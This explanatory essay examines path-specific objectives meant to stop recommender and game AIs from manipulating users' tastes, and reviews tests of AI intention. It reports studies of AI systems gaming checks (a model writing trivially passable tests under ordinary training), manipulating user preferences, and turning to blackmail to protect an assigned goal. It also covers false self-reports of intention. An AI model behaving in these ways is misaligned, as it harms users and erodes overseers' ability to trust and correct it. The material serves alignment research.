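An agent that maximises ordinary clicks shows ordinary posts. It doesn't need to care about users, because the lost clicks are enough to deter it from showing alarming posts. If the score sets every user's mood to calm, alarming posts score 5 and the agent shows them. Setting mood to its baseline value leads to the same choice, since users are calm under ordinary posts. An agent trained on either path-specific objective therefore makes every user anxious, whereas ordinary training would have left them calm.

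The total effect of alarming posts is −15, the sum of a natural direct effect of 5 and an effect of −20 through the user's anxiety. The objective leaves out the effect through anxiety. The trained agent gains nothing from the anxiety and would show the same posts if nobody became anxious, so it does not intend the harm.

Setting Z to 1 would restore the deterrent here, but in the original payoff table that constant made the recommender show polarising posts.

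The designer could try to remove only the gains by scoring each action at the lower of its real utility and its utility with the baseline mediator. Alarming posts would then score −15. Polarising posts in the original table would score 5.2, compared with 5.4 for ordinary posts, so the agent would show ordinary posts in both cases. But this score gives the agent an incentive to prevent any change in users that would reduce its clicks. For example, it would have a reason to withhold an article that might persuade someone to spend less time online.

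### Influence without an incentive

Carey uses a separate term, impact incentive, for influence that may or may not be useful to the agent. There is an impact incentive on Z if every optimal policy, in at least some circumstances, moves Z further than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. A diagram admits one whenever Z and utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no path runs from Z to utility. Under a path-specific objective, the diagram still admits an impact incentive on real tastes, because the posts still affect both those tastes and the score.

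A recommender trained on either objective may still show persuasive videos, because those may be the ones users would click on even if their preferences never changed. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content he finds most interesting. They call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and leave them for future work.

Side effects can also be as finely tuned as deliberate manipulation. Carey illustrates this with a Q-learner, a program that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, it has an incentive to control the next state of its environment, but if we model only the part that picks the highest estimate, its effect on the next state is a side effect. The program steers the next state equally well whichever model we use.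 A diagram without a control incentive is therefore reassuring only if it also covers the process that produced the agent's estimates.

### Drift in the recommender experiment

In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, influence remains after the incentive has gone. The simulation, adapted from Krueger and colleagues' 2020 work, has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the program draws some users, and a small neural network picks an article for each. The chance of a click depends on the user's current interest in that type of article, and a click earns a reward of 1.

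Users who click become more loyal and appear more often. Users also become more interested in whatever type of article they see. Farquhar and colleagues treat interests as delicate but not loyalty, because it is acceptable for a recommender to try to win loyalty by giving good service.

A population of networks learns in this way over 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. Without correction, the networks gradually attract predictable users and make those users' tastes even more predictable. The path-specific versions include imputed interests in the score used to choose which networks to copy.

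Farquhar and colleagues ran 100 random seeds and measured how far users' interests moved from where they started. All three kinds of imputed value slowed the drift, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended.

People's interests still drifted, however. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, which can't have come from an incentive because that recommender learned nothing. Accurate recommenders cause more drift than random ones because they show people the same topics more often. For example, Krueger and colleagues' method of moving networks between environments at first reduced drift because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, and drift increased.

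The simulation assumes that people grow fonder of whatever they see, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about real platforms. Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't say how much better off users were with less drift, because they did not claim to know which interests people should have. In the barging experiment, they could add a penalty for the harm.

The experiment violates Farquhar and colleagues' stability condition, which requires that actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to harm it. A single behaviour that harms a state without aiming at it shows that the state is unstable. By that standard, every manipulable state is unstable, because an agent could take the manipulator's actions for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat stability as a matter of degree that depends on the setting. They think stability is more plausible for systems that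 designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward. They add that the earlier proposals they generalise, including frozen preference models and decoupled approval, need the same condition, although this had gone unacknowledged.

### When another variable carries the same information

Another objection is that the incentive may survive in practice, because an agent has to learn its score from data. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, illustrate this with a mobile game whose operator uses an AI to choose each new player's opponent. If the new player loses to someone with an expensive weapon, he may conclude that he lost because of the weapon and buy one. The AI maximises spending, and the delicate variable is the player's ranking of the weapons. To remove the incentive, the designer scores each match by what the player would spend if he kept his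 original ranking.

This works if the opponents' swords differ only in appearance and price. The player learns to value swords from either match. With his original ranking, he regards the two swords as equally good, so he buys the cheaper one and the AI gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the expensive sword.

Suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. It is no better than the sword, but players use it differently, so someone who loses to a mace also starts to learn how to fight with one. This skill is not delicate, so the score uses whatever level of skill the match produced. To score the match, the AI has to predict what a player would spend if he had gained this skill but still ranked the weapons equally. It has never seen such a player, because skill and ranking always change together.

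Suppose the sword costs 2 and the mace 10. Two predictive models fit all the data:

| Skill | Ranking | In the data? | Predicted spending if ranking drives purchases | Predicted spending if skill drives purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Equal | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Mace | Mace preferred | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Mace | Equal (imputed) | No | 2 | 10 |

An AI that learns the first model has no reason to choose the opponent with the mace, but one that learns the second still chooses that opponent, as it would have without the imputed ranking. If players buy the weapons they know how to use, the second model is right, and the AI is using a path the designer chose to permit. But if ranking drives their purchases, the AI has mistaken skill for the cause and continues to manipulate players' rankings.

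More data may help only a little. The missing combination might occur in a few unusual players, such as an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its treatment of every player on the artist's behaviour. Armstrong and Gorman expect such agents either to continue the manipulation or become unpredictable.

Carey and colleagues, who made this proposal, agreed in a reply under the post that an agent without a control incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect, especially if the variable and utility are statistically dependent. To make this clearer, they renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive". Armstrong and Gorman's side responded that the problem is "more dangerous than that", because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Carey and colleagues accepted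 that there might be subtleties here.

The reply is correct about an agent that knows the true causal model, since the exact score gives it no reason to change the ranking, but the objection concerns an agent that has to estimate the score. A designer could reduce the problem by breaking the link between skill and ranking, for instance by teaching some players to use a mace in a tutorial where they don't lose to one. Armstrong and Gorman suggest using a random future event as the mediator, because the AI's current actions carry no information about it. That could work for a shutdown signal but not for a player's opinion.

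The method can still help when the agent's predictions are good. One commenter on the post describes a recommender that chooses a sequence of five links for a user who leaves as soon as he declines one. He clicks on a link about cats half the time. He clicks on his first link about pandas only 40% of the time, but doing so makes him like pandas, and he then clicks on every further link about them. Five panda links therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat links get 0.97. If the links are scored as if his opinion stayed the same, the panda links get only 0.66, so the recommender chooses cats. But the same commenter points out that if every available post changes opinions, no way of scoring them can prevent the influence.

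### Three options

Even an exact objective does not determine what the trained agent intends. With two options, the baseline score and the removal test gave the same result for any action an ordinary agent would choose, but with three options their results can differ.

Suppose a recommender can show ordinary posts, mildly polarising posts (option a) or strongly polarising posts (option b). Users' tastes can be broad (level 0), somewhat narrow (level 1) or very narrow (level 2). The table again shows clicks relative to ordinary posts.

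| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level the posts lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option a | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Option b | 3 | not needed | 4 | 2 |

An ordinary agent chooses a, which actually gets 6 clicks, while b gets 4 and the baseline gets 0. An agent trained with the harm set to zero also chooses a, which then scores 5, while b scores 3 and the baseline scores 0. Setting the harm to its baseline value gives the same scores, because ordinary posts lead to level 0.

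Relative to ordinary posts, choosing a shows no subtractive intent. If tastes stayed at level 0, a would still get 5 clicks, more than the 0 that ordinary posts get. But if tastes were at the level that b produces, a would get only 1 click, less than the 4 that b gets. Choosing a therefore shows subtractive intent relative to b, even though the objective also picks a.

Under Carey's rule for several alternatives, the agent therefore has no subtractive intent relative to b and the baseline together. The comparison with b alone still matters for explaining why the agent preferred a to b, because the explanation depends on their different effects on tastes. The agent's intent relative to b alone is not necessarily bad, since a narrows tastes less than b does. Scoring every action with tastes at level 2 would make the agent choose b, which is worse for users.

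These tests of intent use real clicks. For an agent that cares only about the trained score, tastes are fixed at level 0 and do not affect its preference for a over b. An agent that cares about real clicks prefers a partly because of its effect on tastes. Both agents choose a, so the designer cannot tell from behaviour in training which kind of agent they have.

### Does a trained system adopt the imputed value?

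The imputed value is part of the training program and need not appear in the trained system's reasoning. A neural network that shows ordinary posts might be predicting clicks with tastes held at their baseline value. It might instead have learned a simple aversion to polarising posts, which would produce the same choices during training.

*MONA* makes a similar point about its own method, which removes the incentive to set up rewards for later steps. If developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning did not encourage.

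A system can learn a goal other than the one its training rewards. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the standard version of CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin that is always at the far right. They rewarded the agent for collecting the coin. When they then moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go there instead of to the coin.

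Still, changing the objective tends to change what a system learns. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained models on rewards alone and compared their choices with several known strategies. Models rewarded for the final outcome came closest to the optimal long-term strategy, while models rewarded for immediate progress came closest to a strategy known as KG.

*MONA* reports a similar result for a language model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. When training stopped rewarding the tests for making the next step easier, the model wrote better tests and programs. These results give some reason to expect that a path-specific objective will change behaviour, but they don't give reason to expect that the system will reason with the imputed value.

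### Testing intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues proposed testing for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was among its reasons for acting. The test doesn't require access to the system's reasoning or utility function. They prove that it agrees with their definition of intention for an agent that responds optimally to every such guarantee, provided the agent departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility.

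In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied the test to the CoinRun agents. The standard agent ran to the end of the level even when the coin was right in front of it, so they concluded that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect the coin, so they concluded that it did. In principle the test should also cover sets of outcomes, but they found this infeasible.

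Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then a leading language model. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get him to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple".

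A third test was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the extra sentence may have made it weigh avoiding harm more heavily.

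This is a guarantee test, so it would miss the subtractive intent of the click-maximising recommender in the original payoff table.

A better test for that recommender would vary only the probability p that the posts narrow tastes. An ordinary agent shows polarising posts only if 4 + 6p is more than 5.4, so it switches to ordinary posts once p falls below about 23%. Neither path-specific score depends on p, so a system that switches as p changes has not adopted either imputed value. If the system doesn't switch, it might have adopted one of them, or it might just have learned a fixed habit.

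### Newer tests and their difficulties

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops a method for judging an agent after the event. It uses a record of the agent's behaviour to calculate how much the agent influenced the outcome and how strongly its choices indicate intention. If either result is inconclusive, the method generates similar scenarios and averages the results over them. This guards against reading too much into one episode, but the scenarios still have to resemble situations the agent could face.

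With language models, behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the guaranteed outcome. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted a sentence into models' reasoning asserting that their second-choice action was correct. In the main analysis, the models always switched to that action when they had given their first choice a probability below 70%, and they still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Ward and colleagues added their sentences to the user's message rather than to the model's reasoning, but the result suggests that any such test needs control sentences, like the one in which the user said "apple".

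It is also hard to tell whether a model believes what the tester says. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a tester who tries to change a model's beliefs may only get it to play a role. A model told that an ambulance is coming might accept this as fact or treat it as part of a story. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues more generally that many studies of AI scheming describe models' behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires when their findings do not justify doing so.

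*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) studies why and how often models cause harm when avoiding it conflicts with a goal, as when a model turns to blackmail to protect a goal in its instructions. It presents the same conflict in three formats, one of which requires the model to find the facts in a mailbox, and tests how the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm affect the decision. If a model refrains when the harm is more severe, the harm counts as a reason against acting. That would not show whether a model that does act is using the harm as a means, because someone may dislike a harm and still use it.

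Asking models directly can also fail to show whether they seek harm or only accept it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asks models what they would prefer when harm is a possible side effect of their actions. The misaligned answer is "Accepting or increasing harm if it serves your goals". Both Strategic Bomber, who accepts harm, and Terror Bomber, who seeks it, could choose this answer.

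Models' reports about their own intentions can also be wrong. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put a word into a Claude model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Typically the model correctly said no. But when the researchers also inserted the word's concept into the model's earlier internal activity, the model said it had meant to say the word, and sometimes made up a reason. The model's answer seems to depend on its earlier internal states and not only on the text, and altering those states can produce a false report of intention.
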